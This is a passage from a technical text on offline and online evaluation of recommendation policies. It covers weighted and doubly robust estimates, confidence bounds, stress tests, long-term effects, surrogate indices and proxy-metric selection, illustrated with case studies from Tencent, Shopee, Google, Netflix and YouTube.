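| No limit | 15% | 2.2 points |
| 3 | 11% | 1.4 points |
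| 2 | 9% | 1.0 point |

With a clipping limit of 2, the candidate looks worse than the current policy, which gets 11%. When results can't be negative, clipping can only lower the estimate, and the drop is largest for policies that differ most from the current one. Engineers should therefore check whether a candidate ranks the same against other policies under several limits.

The doubly robust estimate reduces the reliance on large weights by adding a model $\hat q(x,a)$ that predicts the result of each choice:

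$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\hat q(x_i,\pi) + w_i\bigl(r_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\hat q(x_i,\pi)$ is the model's average prediction over the choices that the candidate policy would make. Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 10% for the article and 16% for the video. The model alone would then estimate the candidate's click rate at 13%. The log has four more video clicks than the model predicts, each with a weight of 5, which adds two percentage points and brings the estimate to 15%. The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the model is right.

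The model improves precision only as far as it can predict individual results. Clicks are mostly unpredictable, so in this example the standard error falls only from 2.2 to 2.1 points. The model also predicts results for choices missing from the log, where there is no data to correct those predictions.

### Why a search finds the errors

Estimates have much larger errors for candidates far from the current policy than for those close to it. Picking the highest estimate therefore favours the candidates whose performance the company knows least about.

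Suppose we test 200 candidates, none of which has any real effect. Half differ slightly from the current policy, and their estimated gains have a standard error of 0.1 points. The other half differ greatly, and theirs have a standard error of 1 point. The candidate with the highest estimate will almost always come from the second group, with an apparent gain of about 2.5 points. A more powerful search makes this worse, because it can propose candidates further from anything in the log.

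A search can also favour policies whose choices are missing from the log. Swaminathan and Joachims describe this problem for policies scored by something bad, such as the number of posts that users hide. A policy that makes none of the recorded choices gets a weight of zero on every record, so its estimated number of hidden posts is zero, which is the best possible score. Its estimated variance is zero too. They fix this by rescaling the results so that zero is the worst value, which gives such a policy the worst score.

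### Ranking by a lower confidence bound

Ranking candidates by a pessimistic estimate counters the preference for imprecise ones. In its simplest form, the score is

$$L(\pi) = \hat V(\pi) - z\,\widehat{\text{SE}}(\pi)$$

where a larger $z$ means more caution. For a single policy, $z = 1.645$ gives a value that the true performance exceeds with 95% confidence. In the example with 200 useless candidates, that is not enough. The winner's apparent gain of 2.5 points shrinks to about 0.9 and still looks real. Correcting for all 200 comparisons raises $z$ to 3.48, which puts the bound for the best imprecise candidate at about −1.0 and for the best precise one at −0.1. Neither is above zero, so the company keeps its current policy.

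Chapagain subtracts a penalty proportional to the average squared weight, which limits the variance of the inverse-propensity estimate. In the video example, this average is 2.8 if the current policy shows the video 10% of the time, and 25 if it shows it 1% of the time. With a penalty of 0.5 points per unit, the candidate's score falls from 15% to 13.6% in the first case and to 2.4% in the second. The current policy, whose average squared weight is 1, drops by only half a point, so it scores below the candidate in the first case and above it in the second. Chapagain also proves a guarantee whose margin for sampling error grows by only about half as the number of candidates rises from one to 300. The guarantee applies to a list of candidates fixed in advance, so it does not cover a search that reads each score before proposing the next candidate.

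Valid bounds are difficult to calculate because a few weights can be enormous. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) studied sequences of decisions, where the weights for successive steps multiply. In one test, 100,000 recorded attempts at a simulated driving task gave a new policy an estimated score of 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest observed weighted result was about 316, but values above two billion were possible. A standard formula that allows for the largest possible value gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000. Their method, which caps the weighted results, gave 0.154. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also valid for the original. They choose the cap with a twentieth of the data and calculate the bound from the rest, because tuning the cap on the same records would introduce selection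 bias.

Thomas and colleagues also tested an advertising policy in a simulator built from a large company's website data. The current policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per sequence of 20 advertisements and the new one 0.086, a gain of 12%. With two million recorded sequences, the lower bound on the new policy's performance was 0.077, less than 1% above the current policy. With five million, it was 0.0803, or 5% above. A lower bound is thus a poor forecast of the gain, but it gives a company a reason to try the policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same researchers, uses such bounds in a procedure where the user sets a minimum performance and the acceptable chance of getting a policy below it.

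Similar work trains a new ranking from logged clicks and corrects for the fact that people click less on lower results. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, optimises a lower bound on performance so that the new ranking should be at least as good as the one in use. With few data, this keeps the new ranking close to the old one. But the guarantee fails if its model of how people click is wrong. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024), in *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, found that a safe version of the doubly robust method could harm performance in unexpected circumstances. Their alternative makes no assumption about clicks and removes the training reward for moving far from a ranking known to be safe. This protects against a wrong click model, but it probably makes very different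 and much better rankings harder to find.

### Repeating the test under other conditions

A confidence bound describes only the population and period in the log. Stress tests change something else and check whether the gain remains.

Out-of-time validation tests a candidate on data from a later period than the search used. A random split is a weaker test because both parts come from the same period. Engineers must finalise the candidate and all its thresholds before they look at the later data. If they adjust anything afterwards, the later data becomes part of the search.

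Testing by segment can reveal harm that an average hides. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026), an account of an agent platform at the Chinese company Tencent, gives an example from live results. A new recommendation model raised revenue per thousand views by 10 to 31% in four of seven regional groups served by one phone company and made no clear difference in the other three. For customers of a second phone company, the platform found nine groups in which the model would have lowered revenue, and the operators returned them to the old rules, expecting to gain 14 to 45%. Ao and colleagues give no confidence intervals for individual groups and did not correct for the number of groups, so the expected gain is probably too high. The groups that look worst do so partly by chance (the winner's curse in reverse).

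Repeat training reduces the effect of randomness in the training process. Training usually starts from random numbers and reads the data in random order, so the same code produces a slightly different model each time. Engineers can train both the candidate and the baseline several times with different random seeds and compare the averages. If a single comparison has a standard error of 0.0006, as in the invented search in the last section, and all of it comes from training, five runs of each version reduce it to 0.00027. A gain of 0.001 is then 3.7 standard errors from zero instead of 1.7. Repeat training would also have provided the noise estimate that AutoLR lacked. It doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample of users, because every run uses the same held-out data.

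### Twenty perturbed runs at Tencent

Perturbation tests change a candidate's parameters slightly. If this removes the gain, the search has probably found a narrow peak whose gain will not persist under ordinary variation.

Ao and colleagues ran this kind of test on the page that people see after a payment. Staff set a weight for each item on the page, and the platform recalculates which items would have won under other weights. It replayed 8.44 million requests from one day and recommended changes to four items, with expected increases in daily revenue of 18 to 47% per item. The platform then ran 20 trials in which it varied the parameters by up to 20% either way, and all 20 results were positive.

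The paper's introduction describes this as a 100% probability of improvement, but its statistical caveats are more careful. If none of $n$ trials fails, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, is

$$\frac{n}{n + 1.96^2} = \frac{20}{23.84} = 83.9\%$$

The result is therefore compatible with the gain disappearing under about one in six perturbations. Raising the lower bound to 95% would take 73 trials without a failure, and raising it to 99% would take about 380. Replays take little compute, so there is little reason to stop at 20 trials.

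The larger weakness is that all the trials used the same day's requests. If people behaved unusually that day, every trial would contain the same error, and running more trials would not fix it. The 83.9% applies to small changes in the parameters, not to other days. The staff adopted three of the four changes, and revenue moved in the predicted direction over the next 14 days. Ao and colleagues have not yet compared the size of the revenue change with the forecast.

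Using the replay data, the platform divided each item's final score by its predicted click rate and found that one item's actual weight was 67 times lower than the weight staff had set. A separate system for limiting traffic had changed it. A forecast based on the configured weights would have evaluated a policy the platform was not running.

### A 48% gain that did not justify a launch

*Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) combines most of these tests in one procedure and applies it to advertising auctions, where the policy sets the floor, the lowest price at which the platform will sell an advertising space. The data are public logs from the advertising company iPinYou. The first set covers 53.3 million opportunities to sell a space over seven days, of which 12.2 million ended in a sale.

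They compared 18 ways of raising floors with the existing ones. Their replay assumes that every advertiser would have made the same bid. If $D_i$ is 1 for a completed sale, $b_i$ is the bid, $p_i$ the price paid and $f_i$ the new floor, the average revenue is

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\,\mathbf{1}\{b_i \ge f_i\}\,\max(p_i, f_i)$$

A sale still goes through if the bid reaches the new floor, and the advertiser then pays the higher of the old price and the new floor. The best rule raised low floors to the 75th percentile of existing floors, but only where the bid exceeded the old floor by at least 100 price units. It increased revenue by 47.7% in the replay.

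Each candidate also had to pass seven conditions:

| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Revenue per opportunity | Up by at least 0.5% |
| Sales kept, whole period | At least 98% |
| Sales kept, worst day | At least 98% |
| Clicks kept | At least 97% |
| Conversions (such as purchases) kept | At least 90% |
| Clicks plus ten times conversions, kept | At least 97% |
| Daily revenue | Up on every day |

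Sixteen of the 18 candidates met all seven conditions, and the other two failed only because they gained too little. The conditions were easy for the winner to meet because it raised a floor only where the recorded bid was well above the old floor, and it kept every sale in the later test. The replay also held users' behaviour fixed, so keeping every sale meant keeping every click and conversion. Advertisers would pay 47.7% more for the same clicks, but none of the conditions measures their costs.

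Shekhar and Howard then estimated the effect with the doubly robust method, using a simulated policy with known propensities because the logs contain none. The 10th percentile of the estimates across resampled data was a gain of 45.8%. It stayed positive when they widened the uncertainty to imitate an effective sample a twentieth as large. Sampling noise is therefore small compared with the gain. These results are little evidence of how well the real log covers the new floors, because the coverage came from the simulation. The gain was also generally positive in the largest segments.

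The out-of-time test left all 18 rules unchanged and replayed a second set of 10.6 million opportunities, recorded over nine days. The winner came first again, with a gain of 43.9%. Its daily gain ranged from 40.0% to 61.2%.

The remaining danger was that advertisers would change their bids. Shekhar and Howard calculated that the rule would stop being profitable if such reactions reduced the new revenue by

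$$\frac{0.477}{1 + 0.477} = 32.3\%$$

They treat this as a large margin, but the rule gives advertisers an easy way to avoid paying more, because a bid less than 100 units above the old floor does not trigger a higher floor. If every affected advertiser lowered its bids to just below that point and still won at the old prices, the new revenue would fall by exactly 32.3%, erasing the whole gain. Some advertisers might not notice, and some would lose auctions by bidding less, but the log cannot show how many would try.

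The procedure's verdict was "validate online". It recommended calculating the new floors for one or two weeks without using them, to record the missing probabilities, and then running a live experiment. Five simpler procedures chose the same rule and would have launched it. Each relied on the replay alone, the replay with the seven conditions, the doubly robust average, its lower tail, or the later period.

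This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Shekhar and Howard defined the simpler procedures as launching whichever rule ranked first. Their own procedure cannot recommend a launch without live evidence, so no result from the log could have changed its verdict from "validate online" to "launch". The comparison is still useful because it separates choosing the best rule from deciding whether to launch it. All the tests agreed on which rule was best, but none measured how advertisers would react. The log also could not show what happens when an advertiser spends its budget faster in one auction and has less for the next, or what would have happened in the auctions that ended without a sale.

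### Recalibrating offline estimates at Shopee

Companies that test candidate policies live can check their offline estimates against the live results. Sortify, a system at the online retailer Shopee, does this every few hours while it adjusts the weights in a ranking formula. *Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that offline estimates overstated some online metrics and understated others, so reducing every estimate by the same proportion could not correct them all.

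Sortify's main offline measure is the share of the ranking that each factor determines. For pairs of products with different scores, the system adds up the absolute differences due to sales value, orders, advertising and other factors, then calculates each factor's share of the total. It averages these shares over many pairs, giving more weight to those near the top. Raising the share for sales value gives that factor more influence on the ranking but does not necessarily make people spend more. In the second round of one experiment, the offline measure rose by 18.2% while actual sales value fell by 3.6%. In the seventh, the offline measure rose by 41.6% and actual sales value by 9.2%.

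For each pair of metrics, Sortify predicts the online change $u_{\text{on}}$ from the offline change $u_{\text{off}}$ with a straight line, and corrects the line after each round:

$$\hat u_{\text{on}} = \alpha\,u_{\text{off}} + \beta, \qquad e = u_{\text{on}} - \hat u_{\text{on}}$$

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + 0.2\,e\,u_{\text{off}}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + 0.2\,e$$

Suppose $\alpha$ starts at 0.3 and $\beta$ at zero. For the second round, the line predicts a gain of 5.5%, which is 9.1 points too high. The correction lowers $\beta$ by 1.8 points but changes $\alpha$ only from 0.300 to 0.297. The system therefore corrects a general overestimate quickly, but it corrects errors that depend on the size of the offline gain very slowly. At this rate, removing 95% of a constant error takes about 14 rounds, or more than two days. A language model can also shift $\beta$ within fixed limits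 when it finds several errors in the same direction.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that offline gains had begun to carry over more reliably by the seventh round. One round is weak evidence for this, and it came from a quiet period in the early morning with about 12,000 impressions. If each group had that many impressions and 3% of them led to an order, the standard error for the change in orders would be about 7 percentage points, so the reported rise of 12.5% could be largely due to chance. Cheng and colleagues also did not run the system without recalibration for comparison.

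Results from a second country are more convincing. The first 11 rounds there lowered sales value by 2.4% on average. In the next 12, only one setting raised both sales value and advertising revenue. Engineers tested that setting, unchanged, for another seven days, in which sales value per user rose by 4.15% and advertising revenue by 3.58%. They then released it. Choosing the best of 12 short rounds tends to overstate its effect (the winner's curse), but the seven-day gains were measured after the choice, so this selection did not inflate them.

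### Failures that leave no trace in the log

Recorded data are good for checking whether a candidate's gain depends on a few heavily weighted records, one lucky training run, an exact parameter value or a single week. Tests on them can also reveal harm to an existing segment, if the current policy sometimes took the actions the candidate would take there. They can also uncover faults in the system itself, such as the weight that was 67 times too low.

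Recorded data cannot show how people will react to a change they have not yet experienced. Advertisers had not faced the new floors, and creators do not adapt to a policy before its release. Out-of-time validation doesn't solve this, because the later data also comes from people under the old policy. The Instagram ranking term whose effect on sessions faded within eight weeks could have passed such a test, since no earlier log would have contained people who had been exposed to it for eight weeks. An exploit that raises the recorded metric in every period will also pass.

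Tests on recorded data can also reject a good candidate. Sortify's offline estimates were too low for some metrics, and a lower confidence bound penalises any policy that does something new. A company that relies on such bounds will keep choosing small variations on its current policy, and each new log will contain little about the alternatives. It can break this cycle by showing a small share of users randomly chosen alternatives and recording the probability of each choice. In the video example, showing the video on 10% of visits instead of 1% raised the effective sample size from 40 to 360. This randomisation is already a small live experiment, because it exposes some users to choices that may be worse.

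## Whether a short-term gain predicts a long-term one

A live experiment measures the reactions of people who have seen the candidate policy, which recorded data lack. But typical experiments last three days to three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and reactions can keep changing for longer. Even a real, statistically significant lift that a second experiment has confirmed can later fade or turn negative.

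### Why a lift changes over time

Some people use a feature more at first because it is new. At Pinterest, a test of notification badges raised daily active users by 7% soon after it began, but by only 2.5% later. Other effects grow as users learn what a service offers and change their habits. When YouTube diversified the recommendations on its home page, the resulting rise in daily viewers grew over more than four months. People can also tire of a policy, for example if it keeps showing them similar posts. Creators may change what they supply once a policy rewards something new.

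In the first three cases, the lift on day $t$ often moves along a curve from a starting value $L_0$ to a lasting value $L_\infty$:

$$L(t) = L_\infty + (L_0 - L_\infty)\,2^{-t/h}$$

Here $h$ is the half-life, the time the lift takes to cover half the distance. With invented values, a plot of daily lift would pass through these points:

| Cause | Half-life | Start | Day 14 | Day 90 | Average of first two weeks |
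|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5 days | 1.00% | 0.31% | 0.20% | 0.55% |
| Learning | 30 days | 0 | 0.17% | 0.53% | 0.09% |
| Fatigue | 30 days | 0.50% | 0.22% | −0.38% | 0.35% |
| Creators' response | – | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |

A search that ranked these four policies by their two-week averages would put the novelty policy first and the learning policy last. But by day 90, the learning policy has the largest lift and the fatigue policy is doing harm.

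The difference between the treatment and control groups barely changes over time when creators respond to the ranking policy, because both groups choose from the same pool of posts. If creators start making worse posts, both groups see them.

Noise also makes the curves hard to see. If the daily errors are independent, the difference between the first week's lift and the second week's has twice the standard error of the two-week average. If a lift that had only just reached significance halved from the first week to the second, the change would be only two-thirds of its standard error. The mix of users also affects the curves, because very active people enter an experiment first. Engineers can reduce this problem by counting days from each user's first exposure instead of from the start of the experiment.

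Short experiments can also make a good policy look bad. When Facebook began sending only the most relevant notifications, people at first spent less time on the service, but after a year they spent more than the control group. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but exceeded the comparison group's after three months. Such reversals seem to be rare, though the evidence is limited because few experiments run long enough to reveal one. Microsoft looked for an experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later significant in the other, and found none.

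### How Google measured users' learning

Google had a strong reason to study how users learn from search advertisements, because people who see poor ones may stop looking at advertisements altogether. Google calls this ads blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two experiment designs that separate this learning from the immediate effect of a change.

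In an invented example, a new policy shows more advertisements and immediately raises clicks by 8%. After three months of it, users click 10% less on whatever advertisements they see. If the usual number of clicks is 100, today's clicks depend on both the user's history and the policy in use today:

| | Sees the old policy today | Sees the new policy today |
|---|---|---|
| Used to the old policy | 100 | 108 |
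| Used to the new policy | 90 | 97.2 |

The result is 108 in a short experiment, a gain of 8% over the baseline of 100, but 97.2 in a long one, a loss of 2.8%.

Google's first design adds a post-period, in which both groups get the old policy after months of treatment and analysts compare them. Because the two groups now see the same thing, any remaining difference comes from what the treated users learned. The disadvantage is that analysts get no result until the treatment ends.

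The second design measures learning as it develops. Google identifies users by browser cookies and each day draws a new random group to see the new policy for that day only. These users are still accustomed to the old policy, so the difference between them and the users who always see the new policy, 108 against 97.2, measures the learning.

Google followed ten changes to its advertising system in this way. Each time, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, and exponential curves with a shared learning rate fitted the results reasonably well. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) attribute the differences mainly to the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked before. Google used the results to forecast long-term effects from short-term measurements. It changed its auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and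 halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages over two years, which benefited the business.

People who delete their cookies drop out of these comparisons, so the results could describe only long-lived cookies. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that if the results merely reflected a bias in cookies, advertisement quality would be unlikely to predict them. Each study also took about three months, so the forecasting model had very few studies to learn from, and several of those tested similar changes. Three months may also be too short for other services. In a multi-year experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

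### The surrogate index

A company that cannot wait three months for each candidate needs a forecast. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose combining several short-term signals into one prediction of the long-term outcome. Suppose a video subscription service wants to know how a candidate affects the share of users who still subscribe after 90 days. It has one short-term signal, whether a user was active or quiet in the first week. The method has four steps:

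1. In past data, fit the long-term outcome on the short-term signal. Here, 86.25% of active users and 58% of quiet users still subscribed after 90 days.
2. Run a short experiment and record the signal. In the control group 40% of users are active, and in the treatment group 45%.
3. Predict the long-term outcome for each group. The control group's predicted retention is 0.40 × 86.25% + 0.60 × 58% = 69.3%. The treatment group's is 70.7%.
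4. Subtract. The forecast is a gain of 1.4 percentage points.

Let $S$ be the short-term signals, $X$ the user's features before the experiment and $Y$ the long-term outcome. The index is the average outcome in past data for users with given signals and features, and the estimated effect is the difference between its averages in the two groups:

$$\mu(s,x) = E[Y \mid S=s,\ X=x,\ \text{past data}]$$

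$$\hat\tau = \overline{\mu(S,X)}_{\text{treatment}} - \overline{\mu(S,X)}_{\text{control}}$$

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method. Let $T$ be the group a user is in, and $G$ whether the user belongs to the experiment or the past data. The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of":

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
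| Unconfoundedness | $T \perp (Y(t), S(t)) \mid X$ | Nothing hidden links a user's group to how they would have behaved under either policy |
| Surrogacy | $T \perp Y \mid S, X$ | Once the short-term signals are known, the group says nothing more about the outcome |
| Comparability | $G \perp Y \mid S, X$ | The same signals lead to the same outcomes in the experiment as in past data |

Randomisation guarantees the first assumption but not the other two. Surrogacy is hard to satisfy for a ranking policy because a released policy keeps affecting users after the first week, and a signal from that week cannot capture those later effects.

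Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard error would have been 35% smaller than with the actual nine-year outcomes, a reduction that would otherwise require about 2.4 times as many people. The estimate is more precise because it replaces each person's actual outcome with a prediction, which removes variation that early employment doesn't explain. But the confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so it can be narrow and still centred on the wrong value if an assumption fails.

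In the subscription-discount experiments described earlier, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* compared the index with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the index and actual revenue gave indistinguishable estimates of the discounts' average effect. A targeting policy chosen for its revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

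### A good predictor with the wrong sign

In the four-step example, the forecast gain of 1.4 points could be wrong about the direction as well as the size. Suppose half of the subscribers are settled and would hardly ever leave, while the other half are wavering:

| | Settled | Wavering |
|---|---|---|
| Active under the current policy | 60% | 20% |
| Active under the candidate | 80% | 10% |
| Retention if active | 95% | 60% |
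| Retention if quiet | 94% | 40% |

These figures reproduce everything in the four steps, including the 86.25% and the 58%. But the candidate makes settled users more active and wavering users less active, and activity affects retention much more among wavering users. Retention rises only from 94.6% to 94.8% among settled users but falls from 44% to 42% among wavering ones, so average retention falls by 0.9 points.

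This is the surrogate paradox, which *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines as a case where a treatment raises the surrogate and the surrogate raises the outcome, yet the treatment lowers the outcome. In the example, activity helps both kinds of user to stay, so the problem is more than a misleading correlation. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes this pattern as a risk for subscription services.

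*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Users with a higher surrogate must tend to have better outcomes. The treatment must raise the surrogate across its whole range, not just on average. And among users with the same surrogate value, the treatment group must do at least as well as the control group. The example meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Quiet users have a retention rate of 58% in the control group but only about 50% in the treatment group, because more of the quiet users in the treatment group are wavering.

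A company can use past data to check whether the first condition holds under the current policy, and a short experiment to check the second. Checking the third requires long-term outcomes for both groups. If the company can recognise wavering users beforehand, perhaps from past cancellations, it can add that feature to $X$, and the index then gives the correct value of −0.9 points. But it cannot add features it does not record, such as how much free time someone has.

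### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Companies with an archive of long experiments can avoid some of these assumptions by checking which quick metrics have moved with the north star before. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this at Google with 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. They score a proxy by how closely its measured effect tracks the true effect on the north star:

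$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics, and the fraction compares the proxy's sampling noise with the variation in its true effects. The noise shrinks in larger experiments, so the best proxy depends on how many users take part. Two invented metrics show the change:

| | Correlation $\rho$ | Noise ratio, small experiment | Quality | Noise ratio, ten times the users | Quality |
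|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits in week one | 0.8 | 8 | 0.27 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Clicks in week one | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.38 |

Clicks are slightly better in the small experiment and much worse in the large one. On tests not used for fitting, a combination of three metrics, with weights adjusted to each experiment's size, had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.258 for the best single metric.

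The true correlation is difficult to estimate because the two metrics share sampling noise. If chance puts more active people in the treatment group, both clicks and return visits look better, even if the candidate does nothing. Across an archive, the observed relationship is therefore a sum:

$$\text{Cov}(\text{measured effects}) = \text{Cov}(\text{true effects}) + \text{Cov}(\text{sampling errors})$$

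Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, while the sampling errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The measured effects then have a correlation of (0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / 3 = 0.53. In Google's own data, the sampling errors of many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with those of the north star. Analysts can show the problem by randomly reshuffling which users count as treated. This removes any true effect, but the measured effects on the proxies and the north star are still correlated.

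The simplest remedy is to measure the proxy on a random half of each experiment's users and the north star on the other half, so that the same chance variation doesn't affect both. *The Noise Is the Signal* did this for 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando. Proxies chosen by their uncorrected correlation scored 0.562 when the proxy used for each decision and the payoff used to judge it were measured on the same customers, and 0.249 when they were measured on different customers.

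Subtracting the shared noise can still make the choice of proxy worse. Suppose proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the north star metric and proxy B has 0.8, and the shared noise adds 1.0 to A's covariance and 0.4 to B's. The observed covariances are then 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the noise shrinks the gap to 0.2 but leaves the uncertainty from having few experiments unchanged, so ordering the two proxies as reliably as before would take sixteen times as many experiments.

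In simulations based on Zalando's archive, the uncorrected method ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly. The figure was 73.0% and 64.3% for two methods that removed all the shared noise, and 85.4% for one that corrected only for the proxy's own noise. This result depends on the better proxies also having more shared noise, as they tended to at Zalando. The opposite could happen at a company that often tests sensational headlines, because customers who click more also tend to buy more, but such headlines raise clicks and lower purchases. A company should check its own archive with split halves before deciding whether to subtract the shared noise.

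An archive contains changes that earlier teams made for their own reasons, and a search that optimises the proxy may find a different kind of change (a case of Goodhart's law). Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a team that knows activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60 and starts sending a notification every seven days. The notification raises day-7 activity, but the past relationship between day-7 and day-60 activity no longer applies.

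### Two hundred tests at Netflix and newer evidence from DoorDash

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked how often a forecast would have led Netflix to the same decision as waiting. The tests compared 1,098 versions of its personalisation algorithms with control groups. For each member $i$, a linear model predicted the daily average of a metric over 63 days from its values on the first 14:

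$$\hat\mu_i = \hat\beta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{14} \hat\beta_t\,Y_{it}$$

Netflix fitted the model on data either from the same members before the test or from another test in the same area. The forecast effect was the difference between the groups' average predictions.

The forecast and the 63-day measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the versions that would have launched based on the forecast, 79% also had a significant gain over 63 days (the precision). Of the versions with a significant 63-day gain, the forecast identified 65% (the recall). None of the versions that would have launched based on the forecast turned out to be significantly harmful.

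The 95% agreement is less impressive than it looks. About 79% of the versions had no significant effect over 63 days, so a rule that called every version neutral would have agreed with the long measurement 79% of the time. The figures are also inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues report that about 86.5% of the forecasts were not significant, so the forecasts and the long measurement must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of versions, and agreement was at most 92.5%. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average, so a gain that vanished on day 15 would still have raised it.

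Despite the lower recall, Zhang and colleagues favour short tests. A company would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the gains the forecast misses, and shortening tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. Their argument assumes that extra tests take almost no resources, that the ideas tested are as good as the earlier ones, and that the gains add up. An automated search can supply extra ideas with little effort, but it may run out of good ones. The results also come from tests that teams let run for 63 days, and teams usually end tests with very large effects early.

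Newer evidence from DoorDash, a food-delivery company, is less favourable. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) used 196 experiments to predict the effect on day 55 from data up to day 20. If surrogacy and comparability held and the relationships were linear, early values should predict later ones in the same way for the control group's averages and for the treatment effects. The data were inconsistent with this (p = 0.000023). Treatment effects changed differently over time from the underlying metrics and were generally steadier.

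Their alternative predicts the long-term effect directly from the short-term effects. It finds past experiments with a similar pattern of early effects, typically about a quarter of the archive, and fits a line to them. Hartog and colleagues tested it by repeatedly predicting the next 50 experiments from earlier ones. Its errors were smaller than those of two methods that predict the metric in each group. They had only group averages, so they could not compare it with a surrogate index built from individual users' data. Their theory also treats sampling noise as negligible. In smaller experiments, the noise that early and late effects share would make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

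### Simulated users

Some companies now use language models to simulate users, which gives them a result before any human sees the candidate. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, a paper from Spotify, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) treat the simulated response as another surrogate. It therefore has to be calibrated against human responses and relies on the same assumptions of surrogacy and comparability. In an archive of headline tests, the raw simulated responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people, and a flexible calibration closed the gap.

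Averaging several simulated responses for each user reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a model that systematically mispredicts how people react. Calibration on past tests also cannot confirm that the relationship holds for a new kind of change. Persson and colleagues conclude that human tests are correct by design, whereas the correctness of simulated tests has to be assumed. A long-term forecast adds a second uncertain step, because simulated reactions must predict people's immediate reactions, and those must predict behaviour months later.

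### YouTube's two loops

YouTube's automated search uses quick proxies to find candidate changes and slower metrics to evaluate them. Wang and colleagues built it around two language-model agents. The offline agent starts a new run each day and, every five minutes, proposes changes, starts training jobs or scores finished models. It scores most changes by the model's prediction error on recorded data. If a change alters the reward, those errors aren't comparable, because a simple reward is easier to predict than a complex one, so the agent instead uses measures such as the predictions' correlation with long watches.

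Once a day, the online agent ranks the candidates, sends the best few to live experiments, collects the north-star results and ends experiments that have fallen down the ranking. Both agents read and add to a shared Experiment Journal, which lists every configuration with its offline score and any live result. The offline agent can therefore avoid kinds of change that looked good on the proxy but failed with users. People supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics.

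These are the reported lifts, in per cent, with 95% intervals. The last two rows come from a second YouTube surface:

| Change | Across YouTube | On the surface itself |
|---|---|---|
| New training algorithm | +0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Training four times faster | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06 (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09 (0.04 to 0.15) |
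| New network design | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14 (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refinement of that design | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New reward | +0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17 (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Tuned reward | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) |
| New training algorithm, second surface | +0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |
| New network design, second surface | +0.08 (0.04 to 0.13) | +1.10 (0.98 to 1.22) |

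Three of the nine changes had no detectable effect across YouTube. Two of them were meant to speed up training, so no change in the metrics was a good result, although one could still have caused a loss of up to 0.05% and the other up to 0.03%. The third, the refined network design, raised the metric on its own surface by 0.12% but produced no detectable gain for the whole site. Some of the extra use may have come from other parts of YouTube.

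The intervals apply only to the period when the experiments were running. Wang and colleagues expect live feedback within days or weeks and report no later measurements, so we cannot tell from the lifts whether any gain lasted for months. The slow loop may even favour gains that fade. If an effect builds with a half-life of 30 days, its average over the first two weeks is only about 15% of its final size, and an agent that re-ranks experiments every day could end the test before the effect appears.

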